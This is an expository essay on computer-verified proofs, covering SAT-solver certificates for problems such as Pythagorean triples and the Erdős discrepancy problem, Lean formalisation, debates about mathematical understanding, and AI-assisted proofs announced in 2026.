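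Subercaseaux and colleagues found a small error while formalising the proof. The encoding assumes that the points run from left to right and also anticlockwise around the first point. To justify this, Heule and Scheucher moved the points by a transformation that should preserve all the above-or-below facts. It sent (x, y) to (x/y, −1/y), which works only if x/y increases from one point to the next around the first. In fact, the slope y/x increases, so Subercaseaux and colleagues used (y/x, 1/x) instead. They also corrected a misprint in another condition, which was correct in the original code. The theorem still held, as the Kepler conjecture did when Hales and his team repaired his proof of it. Formalising the argument took about 300 hours and 4,700 lines of Lean.

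They then ran the solver again on the formula Lean had produced, split into 312,418 cases. A formally verified checker examined each certificate as the solver wrote it. Lean's kernel did not check the certificates itself, and the team entered the checker's verdict in Lean as an axiom, so readers have to trust that the formula Lean produced is the one the solver refuted. They admitted that this connection "has room for improvement".

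### Searches without certificates

Many older results rest on search programs that left no certificate. One concerns *projective planes*, finite arrangements of points and lines in which any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines meet in exactly one point. A plane of order ten would have 111 points and 111 lines, with 11 points on each line. In 1989 Clement Lam, Larry Thiel and Stanley Swiercz reported that their programs had searched every possibility and found no such plane. An independent search in 2011 also found none. But a program that skips some cases by mistake could miss a plane, and neither search left a record that anyone else could check.

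In 2021 Curtis Bright and four colleagues repeated the search for a projective plane of order ten with SAT solvers, which produced certificates. They confirmed that no such plane exists, but found inconsistencies in both earlier searches. Independent reruns, which the referees of the four colour theorem relied on in 1976, are useful evidence, but two programs can agree on the right answer even when both contain mistakes.

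Sometimes the published answer is wrong. Mathematicians count the ways to place the fewest queens that can attack every square of a chessboard, treating rotations and reflections as the same. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences gives 43 for a 16-by-16 board, but Taha Rostami and Bright found 371 with a SAT solver in 2025. Szeider (2026) confirmed their count with a formal proof in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, and noted that the encyclopedia still listed 43 that August.

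*Certified computations on no-three-in-line problems* (2026) describes a choice between the two methods. The problem is to place points in a cubic grid without putting three on one line. An ordinary search would have taken an estimated 88 days on one processor core, while a SAT solver took minutes. The authors chose the solver mainly because a widely used checker could verify its certificate without relying on any of their software. Only their own code could have shown that the ordinary search missed nothing.

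A certificate can also contain steps that nobody has checked. A solver can list every solution of a formula by finding one, adding a clause that excludes it, and searching again. The added clause does not follow from the formula. The certificates in *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025) mark such clauses as "trusted", and the checker accepts them without checking them. Rostami and Bright's count of queens also relied on trusted clauses, so Szeider solved those cases again without them.

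### Larger and newer proofs

The largest proof of this kind concerns a simpler rule than Graham's. In 1917 Issai Schur studied how far one can colour the whole numbers with a given number of colours so that no a, b and c of the same colour satisfy a + b = c, where a and b may be equal. With two colours the limit is 4, and the proof takes a few lines. If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue, because 1 + 1 = 2, and 4 must be red, because 2 + 2 = 4. So 3 must be blue, because 1 + 3 = 4. Then 5 cannot be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue, because 2 + 3 = 5.

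Heule proved in 2018 that the limit for five colours is 160. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, give the certificate's size as two petabytes, ten times that of the Pythagorean triples certificate. The problem involves only 161 numbers, so the length of such a proof depends very little on how large the problem is.

Newer proofs are smaller, but some are more closely connected to the theorem. Szeider's tool reads a certificate while the solver is writing it, runs a formally verified checker inside Lean and turns the result into a Lean theorem that other proofs can use. Like the counting tool described earlier, it relies on Lean's compiler as well as the kernel. Szeider damaged certificates and the checker's saved states in 13 ways, and Lean produced no theorem in any of these tests.

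His largest complete example concerns the numbers 1 to 312. Every way of colouring them red and blue produces either three equally spaced red numbers or 18 equally spaced blue ones, and 312 is the smallest number for which this is true. He also proved in Lean that the encoding is correct, so readers need only check that the final statement matches the intended theorem.

| Problem | Cases | Certificates | What the researchers kept |
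|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples, 2016 | 1,000,000 | almost 200 terabytes | 68 gigabytes of cubes |
| Empty hexagon, 2026 rerun | 312,418 | 174 terabytes | nothing |
| Equally spaced numbers up to 312, 2026 | 909,558 | 25.9 terabytes | nothing |
| Queens on a 19 by 19 board, 2026 | 262,144 | 566 gigabytes | 96 gigabytes, compressed |

Szeider's rerun of the hexagon problem did not produce a theorem. Every certificate passed, but the rerun used an earlier version of his tool, which gave the certificates of all the cases the same name. As a result, the axioms that Lean recorded for the different cases were contradictory, and anything can be proved from contradictory axioms. Szeider does not claim the theorem, and he would have to solve all the cases again to repair the proof.

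The last column of the table shows a new difficulty, since nobody can check a certificate that no longer exists. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026) reports a computation that keeps only a hash of each certificate once a checker has verified it. Readers can rerun the computation and compare hashes, but they cannot examine the original certificates. Even the Pythagorean cubes are at risk, because Szeider found in August 2026 that their download link no longer worked. Like experiments, these results depend on people being able to repeat the work, although each successful repetition also produces a complete proof.

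### Why 7,825?

The certificate gives no reason for the number 7,825, but Heule and colleagues found part of one by studying the colourings that do exist. They looked for numbers whose colour is the same in every suitable colouring of the first 7,824, once 2,520 is red. There are 2,304 of them, including these four:

- 5,180 and 5,865 are always red, and 5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825².
- 625 and 7,800 are always blue, and 625² + 7,800² = 7,825².

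The first triple forces 7,825 to be blue and the second forces it to be red. Anyone can check this with a calculator, and it explains why 7,825 can't be given either colour. But it doesn't explain why the other four numbers in the triples have fixed colours, and the only known answer to that is another computation.

The colourings also come to a surprisingly abrupt end. The team found a colouring of the first 7,824 numbers in which only 4,925 of the 6,492 numbers that occur in triples need a fixed colour. The other 1,567 can each take either colour, so there are at least 2¹⁵⁶⁷ suitable colourings. None of them can be extended to include 7,825.

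Heule and colleagues called SAT proofs "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view, and thought their theorem might have no readable proof. They also conjectured that a similar limit exists for any number of colours, and speculated that each case might be provable only by a computation like theirs. If these proofs grew fast enough, the general conjecture could be true and still have no proof from the usual axioms of mathematics. Nobody has evidence for this yet, but if it were so, the lack of an explanation would be a fact about numbers that cleverer mathematicians could not change.

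### The four questions

A schoolchild can understand the statement about Pythagorean triples. The hexagon theorem takes more care to understand, but Subercaseaux and colleagues made this easier by stating it with the definition of convexity in Lean's mathematical library. In an earlier formal proof of a related theorem, Filip Marić had defined convexity by the above-or-below facts, so his readers had to confirm that this definition matches the usual one.

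The steps of this proof have been checked more thoroughly than those of most long proofs, as long as someone verifies the encoding too. Checking only a sample would have been a poor substitute. When Heule and colleagues applied their million cubes to the first 7,824 numbers, exactly one cube contained a suitable colouring. A referee who tested a thousand cubes at random would have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it. The referees of the Kepler conjecture's proof could do little more than sample, and this example shows how easily a sample can fail to reveal a single missed case.

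A person reading 25 characters a second without stopping would need about 250,000 years to read the whole 200-terabyte certificate. The plan of the proof, however, fits on a page. The plan is to write two clauses for each triple, split the problem into cases, refute each case, and check that the cases cover everything. In Bassler's terms, the proof is globally surveyable to an unusual degree but not locally surveyable at all.

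People learn much less about why such theorems are true. Benzmüller (2019), in *What is a proof?*, recommends pairing every formal proof, where possible, with one that people can follow, but accepts that the Pythagorean triples problem may have no short proof. In the hexagon problem, however, Heule and Scheucher learned a fact about hexagons by watching the solver. SAT solvers have also settled one case of the Erdős discrepancy problem, and a mathematician later found a general proof.

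Researchers can be confident in a result without understanding every part of their own proof. Subercaseaux and colleagues adapted their Lean proof to show that any 17 points, no three on a line, include the corners of a convex hexagon, which may have other points inside. The change to the encoding was small, and the author who made it did not understand that part of the proof but was fully confident in the result, because Lean's kernel had checked every step.

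## The Erdős discrepancy problem and the question of understanding

One of the researchers on the hexagon project was sure of a theorem without understanding part of its proof. What someone in that position lacks is easier to describe when the same fact has both a machine's proof and a human one. One case of the Erdős discrepancy problem has both, because a SAT solver settled it in 2014 and Terence Tao proved the whole conjecture in 2015.

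In the 1930s Paul Erdős asked about infinite sequences x₁, x₂, x₃, … in which every term is +1 or −1. For any positive whole number d, we can add up every dth term and keep a running total. With d = 3 the totals are x₃, x₃ + x₆, x₃ + x₆ + x₉, and so on. The *discrepancy* of the sequence is the largest absolute value that any of these totals reaches, for any d. In the sequence +1, −1, +1, −1, …, the totals for d = 1 never go beyond 1, but for d = 2 every term is −1, so the totals fall forever. Erdős conjectured that every infinite sequence of +1s and −1s has infinite discrepancy.

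### Twelve terms by hand

If the bound is 1, a person can settle the matter in a few minutes. Suppose that a sequence of 12 terms has discrepancy 1, and let x₁ be +1. (If it is −1, reverse every sign.) Each of the next steps leaves no choice:

1. x₂ is −1, because otherwise x₁ + x₂ would be 2.
2. x₄ is +1, because otherwise x₂ + x₄ would be −2.
3. x₃ is −1, because otherwise the first four terms would add up to 2.
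4. In the same way, x₃ fixes x₆ and then x₅, x₄ fixes x₈ and then x₇, x₅ fixes x₁₀ and then x₉, and x₆ fixes x₁₂ and then x₁₁.

The result is + − − + − + + − − + + −. For d = 3, the third, sixth, ninth and twelfth terms are −, +, − and −, which add up to −2, so the sequence breaks the rule. The first eleven terms satisfy it, so 11 is the limit.

A reader can check all of this and still wonder why it ended badly at 12. A single rule makes it clearer. An even number of +1s and −1s always has an even sum, and the only even number between −1 and 1 is 0. So for any d the first two terms must cancel, and so must the third and fourth, the fifth and sixth, and so on. Applying this rule in two ways gives:

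- x₁₂ = −x₆ = x₃
- x₁₂ = −x₉ = x₁₀ = −x₅ = x₆ = −x₃

Only 0 can equal both x₃ and −x₃. This version uses only six of the twelve terms and doesn't need a value for x₁. It proves the same theorem as the first version and explains it better.

The rule also shows why the next case is so much harder. With a bound of 2, the total after an odd number of terms is 1 or −1, so the next term can take either sign without breaking the bound for that d. A running total fixes the next term only when it has reached 2 or −2. A person working by hand soon has to guess, and the number of guesses keeps growing.

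### The limit of 1,160

The fifth Polymath project, one of a series of open online collaborations that Timothy Gowers started in 2009, took up the problem. A program written for the project found a sequence of 1,124 terms with discrepancy 2 but could not find a longer one. Participants thought it unlikely that anyone could settle the question "just by a clever search of all possibilities on a computer".

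Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa, computer scientists at Liverpool, settled it by computer four years later. In *A SAT Attack on the Erdős Discrepancy Conjecture* (2014), they explain that they gave each term a variable, added variables to record the running totals, and wrote clauses that stop any total from passing 2 or −2. A solver took about 800 seconds to find a suitable sequence of 1,160 terms. For 1,161 terms, it reported that none exists. A second solver took six hours to produce a certificate of this result, which a separate program checked. An infinite sequence with discrepancy 2 would contain a suitable sequence of 1,161 terms, so Erdős was right about the bound of 2.

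The certificate took up 13 gigabytes, which Konev and Lisitsa compared with the size of Wikipedia. They granted that people might doubt how far it counts as a proof, but said it was the best anyone could do for the moment. To look for a reason behind the result, they used a smaller set of clauses that the checker had picked out and that is already contradictory. From this they worked out that steps of up to 358 are enough for the contradiction, although steps of up to 387 could matter in principle. They did not know whether this would help anyone find a human proof.

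A few months later Konev and Lisitsa (2014), in *Computer-Aided Proof of Erdős Discrepancy Properties*, used a more compact encoding and cut the certificate to 850 megabytes. They hoped that a smaller certificate would make it easier to spot patterns and lemmas. They also tried a bound of 3, but after weeks their solvers had produced sequences of only about 14,000 terms. They got further with *completely multiplicative* sequences, in which the term for a product is the product of the terms, so that x₆ = x₂ × x₃. The values at the prime numbers determine the whole sequence. The longest such sequence with discrepancy 3 has exactly 127,645 terms. By relaxing the condition near the end, they also found an ordinary sequence of 130,000 terms, but they had difficulty getting much further.

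### Tao's proof

Tao's proof also begins with completely multiplicative sequences. For these sequences, the choice of d does not affect the size of the running totals, because the terms x_d, x_2d, x_3d, … are x₁, x₂, x₃, … with every term multiplied by x_d.

One such sequence comes close to refuting Erdős's conjecture. We find its nth term by dividing n by 3 until the result is no longer a multiple of 3. The term is +1 if that result has remainder 1 on division by 3, and −1 if it has remainder 2. The sequence begins + − + + − − + − +. At positions that are not multiples of 3, the signs alternate, so these terms add 1 to the running total if n has remainder 1 and nothing otherwise. The terms at multiples of 3 repeat the whole sequence. The running total after n terms is therefore the number of 1s when we write n in base 3. It first reaches 3 at n = 13, which is 111 in base 3, but it takes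 29,524 terms to reach 10 and more than 1.7 billion to reach 20. The total has no bound, but it grows so slowly that a proof of the conjecture can't rely on loose estimates.

The first idea in Tao's proof, which the Polymath project had already worked out, reduces the problem to multiplicative sequences. Much as Fourier analysis breaks a sound into pure tones, a similar calculation on the prime factors of n breaks any sequence of +1s and −1s into completely multiplicative ones, whose terms may be complex numbers of size 1. If the original sequence's totals stayed within a bound for every d, the totals of these multiplicative sequences would also stay within a bound, on average, so it is enough to show that they cannot.

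The second idea concerns short stretches of such a sequence. Suppose the running totals stay between −C and C. The sum of any H consecutive terms is the difference between two running totals, so its size is at most 2C and its square is at most 4C². Expanding the square gives H, from each term times itself, plus the products of different terms. If terms a fixed distance apart were unrelated, those products would average to zero and the average square would be H. This is impossible once H is greater than 4C², which first happens at H = 17 when C = 2. So terms some fixed distance apart must be related.

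Tao had just proved that this can happen only if the multiplicative sequence closely resembles a repeating pattern, apart from a slow drift. His theorem built on recent work by Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł. The base 3 sequence is an example, since it matches the pattern +, −, 0 everywhere except at multiples of 3. A calculation like the one above shows that the totals of such sequences grow without limit, if only slowly. Large totals therefore come either from terms that are too unrelated, when the sequence resembles no pattern, or from the terms that break the pattern it resembles.

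This sketch leaves out the hard part, which is the theorem about imitation. But it does say why Erdős was right.

### What each proof gives

Tao's theorem now implies the 2014 result about the bound of 2, except for the number 1,160. His proof assumes that an infinite sequence exists and derives a contradiction, and it gives no useful figure for how long a finite sequence can be. Someone who wants the exact limit still has to use the certificate.

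| | Twelve terms by hand | Konev and Lisitsa's certificate | Tao's proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it establishes | No infinite sequence stays within 1 | No infinite sequence stays within 2 | No infinite sequence stays within any bound |
| Exact limit | 11 | 1,160 | None |
| Method others can reuse | The cancelling rule, for a bound of 1 | The encoding, but not the steps of the refutation | Both main ideas |
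| Reason | Two routes from x₃ to x₁₂ disagree | None that anyone has found | Totals must grow whether or not the sequence imitates a pattern |

The statement is easy to understand in all three cases. One person can follow the argument for twelve terms, and a specialist can follow Tao's proof, but nobody can read the certificate for 1,161 terms. However, a program verified every step of the certificate, whereas Tao's paper had the usual scrutiny from referees and other readers. In 2015 a cautious person might reasonably have been more certain of the result for 1,161 terms than of the full conjecture, although only Tao's proof explained why its result was true.

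### Methods and plans

The Fields medallist William Thurston argued in his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics* that mathematicians succeed when they help people think about mathematics more clearly. He thought the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof of the four colour theorem arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true as well as know that it was, and had little to do with doubts about the proof. By Thurston's measure, Tao's proof was a success, while the certificate at best prompted further work.

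The discrepancy problem supports Yehuda Rav's view that proofs matter for the methods they contain. The theorem itself has few uses, but the technique behind Tao's second idea has had several. Tao and Joni Teräväinen later used it to prove cases of a conjecture by Sarvadaman Chowla about the prime factors of neighbouring numbers. The certificate is close to the machine in Rav's thought experiment that answers only "true" or "false". Unlike the machine, it provides a record that anyone can check, but a mathematician cannot take a line from it and use it on another problem.

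The 2014 proof does contain methods in Rav's sense, which other people can reuse. One is Konev and Lisitsa's way of recording running totals in a formula. Another is their trick of fixing the sign of x₆₀, which speeds up the search because 60 has many divisors and so x₆₀ affects many running totals. Both methods are in the few pages that Konev and Lisitsa wrote for human readers. The solver added a very large number of steps, but no further ideas that anyone has been able to extract.

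In *Understanding in Mathematics*, Hamami and Morris argue that people understand a proof when they can rationally reconstruct its plan. The plan is a tree that starts from the intention to prove the theorem and divides it into smaller intentions, until each can be carried out by a single inference. A reader has to recover this tree and also reproduce the reasoning that led from each intention to the smaller ones below it. The second requirement matters because a person may confirm every step without seeing why anybody would take it. Hamami and Morris quote Henri Poincaré, who said that most people are not satisfied while the steps seem to them "engendered by caprice".

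They use a small example, the theorem that n² + 3n is even for every whole number n. The proof has two cases. If n = 2k, the sum is 2(2k² + 3k), and if n = 2k + 1, it is 2(2k² + 5k + 2). A reader who sees why one would try even and odd numbers separately has worked out the plan of the proof.

Konev and Lisitsa's proof has a plan of this sort at the top. To show that no sequence of 1,161 terms has discrepancy 2, they write a formula that is satisfiable exactly when such a sequence exists, prove that it has this property, and use a solver to refute it. Any reader can reconstruct these three steps and the reasons for them. But the refutation itself takes up 13 gigabytes. A reader could not reconstruct it in a lifetime, and more time would not help with the second requirement, finding the reasons for its steps. The solver chose its guesses by rules of thumb that tend to shorten searches and have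 nothing to do with running totals, so arguably this part of the proof has no plan to recover.

This account explains very well what is missing from the certificate, but it is less helpful about the two proofs for twelve terms. A careful reader can recover the plan of each, so both count as understood, yet the second tells us more. The same is true of Hamami and Morris's own example, where a second proof avoids the two cases by noting that n² + 3n = n(n + 3) and that one of n and n + 3 is always even. Hamami and Morris set out to explain what it is to understand a proof, which they regard as a usual first step towards understanding why a theorem is true. The comparison suggests that a reader can complete this step and still have a good deal to learn about the theorem.

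### Is the strategy enough?

In *The Science of Brute Force* (2017), Marijn Heule and Oliver Kullmann, who both worked on the Pythagorean triples proof, welcomed proofs beyond human understanding and argued that mathematics and industry both need them. Their argument has some force even in pure mathematics, because for nineteen months the certificate was the only proof that Erdős was right about the bound of 2.

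A second defense of these proofs is that people do understand them, because they understand the strategy. They know what the solver did and why refuting the formula settles the question. On this view the rest is bookkeeping, and nobody demands to follow the bookkeeping in a long multiplication either. Mathematicians often treat the strategy as the most important part of a proof. Granville's *Accepted proofs* discusses flawed proofs that their authors could correct because the plan was robust, and the same thing happened with Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture.

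The discrepancy problem shows why this fails as a general answer. Someone trying to prove that no sequence of 1,160 terms has discrepancy 2 would use the same strategy of writing the formula, showing that it expresses the problem, and trying to refute it. The attempt would fail because the solver would find a sequence. Someone who understands only the strategy doesn't know why it works for 1,161 terms and not for 1,160, because whatever makes the difference is in the part of the proof that nobody has read.

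Grasping a proof's strategy is enough when the strategy itself gives a reason to expect success, as Tao's does. A reader who accepts that the terms of a sequence with bounded discrepancy must be related, that only imitators of repeating patterns have related terms, and that the discrepancy of those imitators is unbounded can see that no such sequence exists. In the proof by SAT solver, the only reason to expect success was that the Polymath program had got stuck at 1,124 terms.

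Heule and Kullmann could reply that some facts may have no better proof, and that it is unreasonable to complain about lacking a proof that does not exist. They may be right about 1,160, and about 7,825 in the Pythagorean triples problem. But in 2014 someone might have said the same about the whole case of the bound of 2, and would have been wrong by September 2015. A long certificate is weak evidence that no short proof exists, because it only records how one program solved the problem with one encoding. Within months, a different encoding made this certificate fifteen times smaller.

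### Degrees and groups

Hamami and Morris's tree makes it natural to think of understanding as a matter of degree, since a reader may recover the top levels but not the lower ones. Someone who has read the sketch of Tao's proof given here understands the proof a little, while an expert in the field who has worked through the theorem about imitation understands it well. Some differences in understanding don't fit on a single scale. Konev and Lisitsa knew more than anyone else about how sequences with small discrepancy behave up to 1,160 terms, and Tao's proof doesn't replace that knowledge.

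Some human proofs have very few readers who follow every detail. In *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues, 2022), the algebraist and Fields medallist Efim Zelmanov writes that certain far-reaching results have been around for a long time, yet only their authors can claim to understand all the details. He hopes that new ideas will change such proofs until people can follow them. If a program told him that a proof was correct but he could see no big ideas in it, he would probably carry on working on the problem as though nothing had happened. The same article reports Peter Scholze's observation that some proofs are now too complex for one person to hold in memory, which is why he had asked people to formally verify one of his own results.

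Perhaps several people can together understand a proof that none of them could understand alone. Tao's proof is encouraging because the understanding that produced it was spread over many people. Participants in the Polymath project supplied the reduction to multiplicative sequences and the calculation for imitators, Matomäki and Radziwiłł supplied the earlier theorem, and Uwe Stroinski, who had read a post on Tao's blog, suggested that Tao's new result might bear on the problem. But they could explain their parts to others, and in the end Tao put the whole argument in one paper.

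The certificate is different, even with unlimited help. Suppose a million volunteers divided it between them. Each would have about 13,000 characters to check, or roughly five pages, which a careful person could do if every line also listed the earlier lines it depends on. Together they would have surveyed the proof. But none of them could explain why the limit is 1,160, and they could not work it out by talking to each other, because each would know only that some clauses follow from others. A group can divide up the work of understanding only if the parts are ideas that its members can explain to each other.

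Tao's proposed test is easier to apply than any of these definitions. At a Stanford symposium in spring 2026, he said that what matters is whether someone can give a talk about a proof and take questions (The Stanford Daily, *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers*, 2026). In his essay of that August, he turned this into a rule for publication: authors should be able to give a clear, expert-level talk on their results. It is not obvious whether Konev and Lisitsa would pass. They could explain the encoding, the search and the check, but not why the limit is 1,160, which is what most listeners would want to know. Still, it would be odd to refuse their paper, because the rule seems meant for authors who don't understand what a machine has given them, and these two understood everything that a person could. A sensible version of the rule would let authors explain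 how they know a result and admit that they do not know why it is true.

### When proofs are plentiful

These questions had little practical importance when proofs without explanations were rare. In *Math 2.0*, a lecture at Caltech on 9 October 2026, Tao (2026) argued that mathematicians had organised their field around the scarcity of proofs, and that AI had ended that scarcity. Solving open problems used to be a good proxy for the longer-term goals of the subject, because anyone who solved one had usually learned something on the way. With enough computing power, people can now get solutions to many open problems quickly, often without any expertise. He called continuing to pursue solutions single-mindedly "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics". He also pointed out that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved, despite the impression press releases may give.

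The Indian Express reports that he compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore a landscape but are not destinations in themselves. The discrepancy problem is a good example, because the Polymath project failed to solve it but produced two of the three main pieces of the eventual proof. If a machine had supplied a verified but unreadable proof in 2009, there would have been less reason to develop them. But mathematicians might have wanted an explanation all the more once they knew the answer, as some did with the four colour theorem, and Konev and Lisitsa's result did not stop anyone from working on the general problem.

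Thurston had seen people lose interest in a subject for a similar reason, although no computer was involved. Early in his career he proved striking theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the field. Thurston came to think that they had wanted to understand the subject for themselves and have results of their own to prove, but he had given them answers in papers that few people could read. When he moved on to the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining how he thought. His proofs about foliations were correct and he understood them, so a human author can cause the trouble Tao describes, though machines can cause it on a larger scale.

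Tao's August essay describes in more detail what has to happen after somebody finds a proof. People have to verify it, explain it clearly, digest and accept it, and finally work it into the standard theory, in its most natural form and with "its right proof rather than its first proof". Each stage is slower than the one before, and AI helps least with the last. Tao also worries that AI systems may make explanations too smooth by removing the apologetic remarks and unusually careful lemmas that, in a person's paper, show where the author struggled and where readers should slow down. This concern fits Hamami and Morris's second requirement, because an author's false starts are among the best clues to why the final plan takes the form it does.

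Other people at the Stanford symposium disagreed about how much of this a machine could take over. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI thought that people might outsource thinking within a few years, but that understanding is something "you cannot outsource". Michael Freedman, a Fields medallist, was more excited than alarmed by the prospect of verified certificates for problems that mathematicians care about but do not understand, and compared that prospect to aliens landing. The two views are compatible, because a verified certificate lets people look for an explanation without worrying that the result is false. John Urschel, a mathematician at MIT who had recently used AI on two long-standing problems, told Abazorius, in *Q&A*, that the true value of a machine's proof comes from a person understanding and absorbing it.

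If that is right, mathematicians will have to reward the work of absorbing proofs, which now earns much less credit than finding them. Tao wants to shift prestige towards exposition and refereeing. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematical videos, proposes more specifically that mathematicians should agree on what makes a good "motivated explanation" and give new ones academic credit comparable to what proofs of open problems have earned in the past. Someone who explained why a sequence with discrepancy 2 cannot have more than 1,160 terms would then have a result to publish, even though Konev and Lisitsa proved the theorem in 2014.

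## The machine-written proofs of 2026: Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. By the time Tao gave his Caltech lecture in October 2026, OpenAI had announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Six weeks after the lecture, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. AI models did much of the work on both proofs, and both came with Lean code that nobody had read in full.

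### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid's velocity changes under pressure, friction and outside forces. The prize problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether its velocity can become infinite somewhere after a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity or blowup. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that blowup can happen. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the proof concerned a forced version of the problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem statement allows a smooth force in a counterexample, so a result of this kind can answer the question as posed, but it does not by itself show that blowup can happen without an outside force.

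According to Gamburd, about ten thousand AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. OpenAI published it as a 166-page text, certified by 616,000 lines of Lean. Within a week the Clay Institute said it was considering announcing that the problem had "apparently been settled". When Gamburd wrote his essay soon afterwards, nobody had publicly said they had read all 166 pages.

Specialists already had much of the idea. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing singular flows by hand for a simpler, frictionless fluid, and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took their approach further in August with the help of AI. Buckmaster explained the main ideas of that work to Tao in a half-hour telephone call. Gamburd writes that OpenAI's system assembled its strategy from the same human research programme. If the 166 pages contain a further idea, nobody had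 yet found it, so mathematicians learned from the announcement that blowup occurs but little more about why.

That same August, Timothy Gowers had asked whether machines could prove theorems by methods that are surprising at first but seem natural in hindsight. As Gamburd notes, nobody has yet applied this test to OpenAI's proof. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result than OpenAI's, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported, but Alpöge's other announcement that day overshadowed it.

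### Zeros, primes and the quasi-Riemann result

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the *zeta function*. If s is greater than 1, the function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended the zeta function to all complex numbers except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points whose real part lies between 0 and 1. Riemann suspected that all these other zeros have real part 1/2.

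The zeros determine how the primes are spread out. Mathematicians have a smooth estimate for the number of primes below x, and Riemann found that each zero adds a wave to that estimate. If the zero has real part β, the wave's height grows roughly like x to the power β. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate is never wrong by much more than √x. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is too high by 38,263, which is less than the square root of a trillion, a million.

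Before 2026 nobody could rule out zeros of the zeta function with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. A "quasi-Riemann" result proves that no zero has a real part above some fixed bound less than 1. OpenAI produced two such results, and the blog post *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) takes their dates from the manuscripts. The 30 September result sets the bound at 7/8, and the 5 October result sets it at 11/12, which is weaker. With a bound of 7/8, the estimated count of primes up to 10⁴⁰ could be off by about 10³⁵, compared with about 10²⁰ under the full Riemann hypothesis.

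OpenAI released the quasi-Riemann proof on 6 October with more than 350 other findings. In *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, Roberts quotes Alex Kontorovich, chair of the mathematics department at Rutgers University, as saying that a person who had done this would receive "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". On 22 October Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech said he believed the 11/12 proof was correct, but that it was too early to say whether it would help with the full hypothesis. Dunn was well placed to judge, because the proof used techniques he had developed with Maksym Radziwiłł. People had edited the text to make it easier to read.

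Other mathematicians soon worked with these results. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists an independent Lean version of the 11/12 argument, a direct Lean proof by Kontorovich for the zeta function, and two formal proofs of refinements of the 7/8 result. It also lists Lean proofs in which Murphy used OpenAI's theorem to study class numbers, which measure how far unique factorisation fails in certain number systems.

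The full Riemann hypothesis implies both boundaries, so after 20 November neither result added to what was known about the zeta function. Their value now lies in their methods, as Yehuda Rav would have expected. The weaker theorem was more valuable in that respect, because a specialist had examined its argument and recognised the ideas in it.

### An argument from divisibility

Alpöge worked on the hypothesis with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November 2026. According to the *Hindustan Times*, he started from an argument, published by Sergei Stepanov in 1969, that proves a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier setting.

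Stepanov's method applies to equations in which only remainders matter. Take a prime p and ask for which x and y, from 0 to p − 1, the numbers y² and x³ + x leave the same remainder on division by p. There are about p solutions, and the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis is that the number of solutions differs from p by at most 2√p. The method is to construct a polynomial that is zero many times over at every x belonging to a solution, in the sense that (x − 3)² is zero twice at 3. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. If it is zero m times at every x belonging to a solution, there are at most D/m such x, so for a given D, a larger m gives a better bound.

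To find out whether a zero is repeated, one takes a derivative, and whole numbers have no derivative. The nearest equivalent is to ask how many times a prime divides a number. An old argument, which goes back to Pafnuty Chebyshev, shows how divisibility limits the primes. The number of ways to choose 10 things from 20 is

(20 × 19 × … × 11) / (10 × 9 × … × 1) = 184,756.

The primes 11, 13, 17 and 19 appear in the top line, and nothing in the bottom line can cancel them. All four therefore divide 184,756, so their product, 46,189, cannot be larger than that. The same reasoning limits the product of the primes between n and 2n for any n. If each prime divided the number m times, the limit would drop to the number's mth root.

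The new proof uses a far more elaborate version of this conflict between divisibility and size. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, it uses elliptic curves and theta functions to construct objects that must be divisible by high powers of primes but cannot be very large. Alpöge used a chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, in place of repeated zeros. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

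The outcome is an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers. In his guide to the proof, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the number theorist Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo calls this bound the main inequality, or (M), and deduces the Riemann hypothesis from it and two further estimates. Roughly, a zero with real part greater than 1/2 would add a wave higher than (M) allows. An upper bound is enough because such a wave cannot stay below its average forever.

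### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge published a four-page note on 20 November but no paper. The proof consists of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, about seven times the size of Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library. Only one file contains comments. The code proves five theorems, which cover the Riemann hypothesis and a generalised version for related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

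Eight days earlier Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published four questions to ask of any proof described as "verified in Lean": whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* applies them to this proof. People outside Anthropic answered all four within days.

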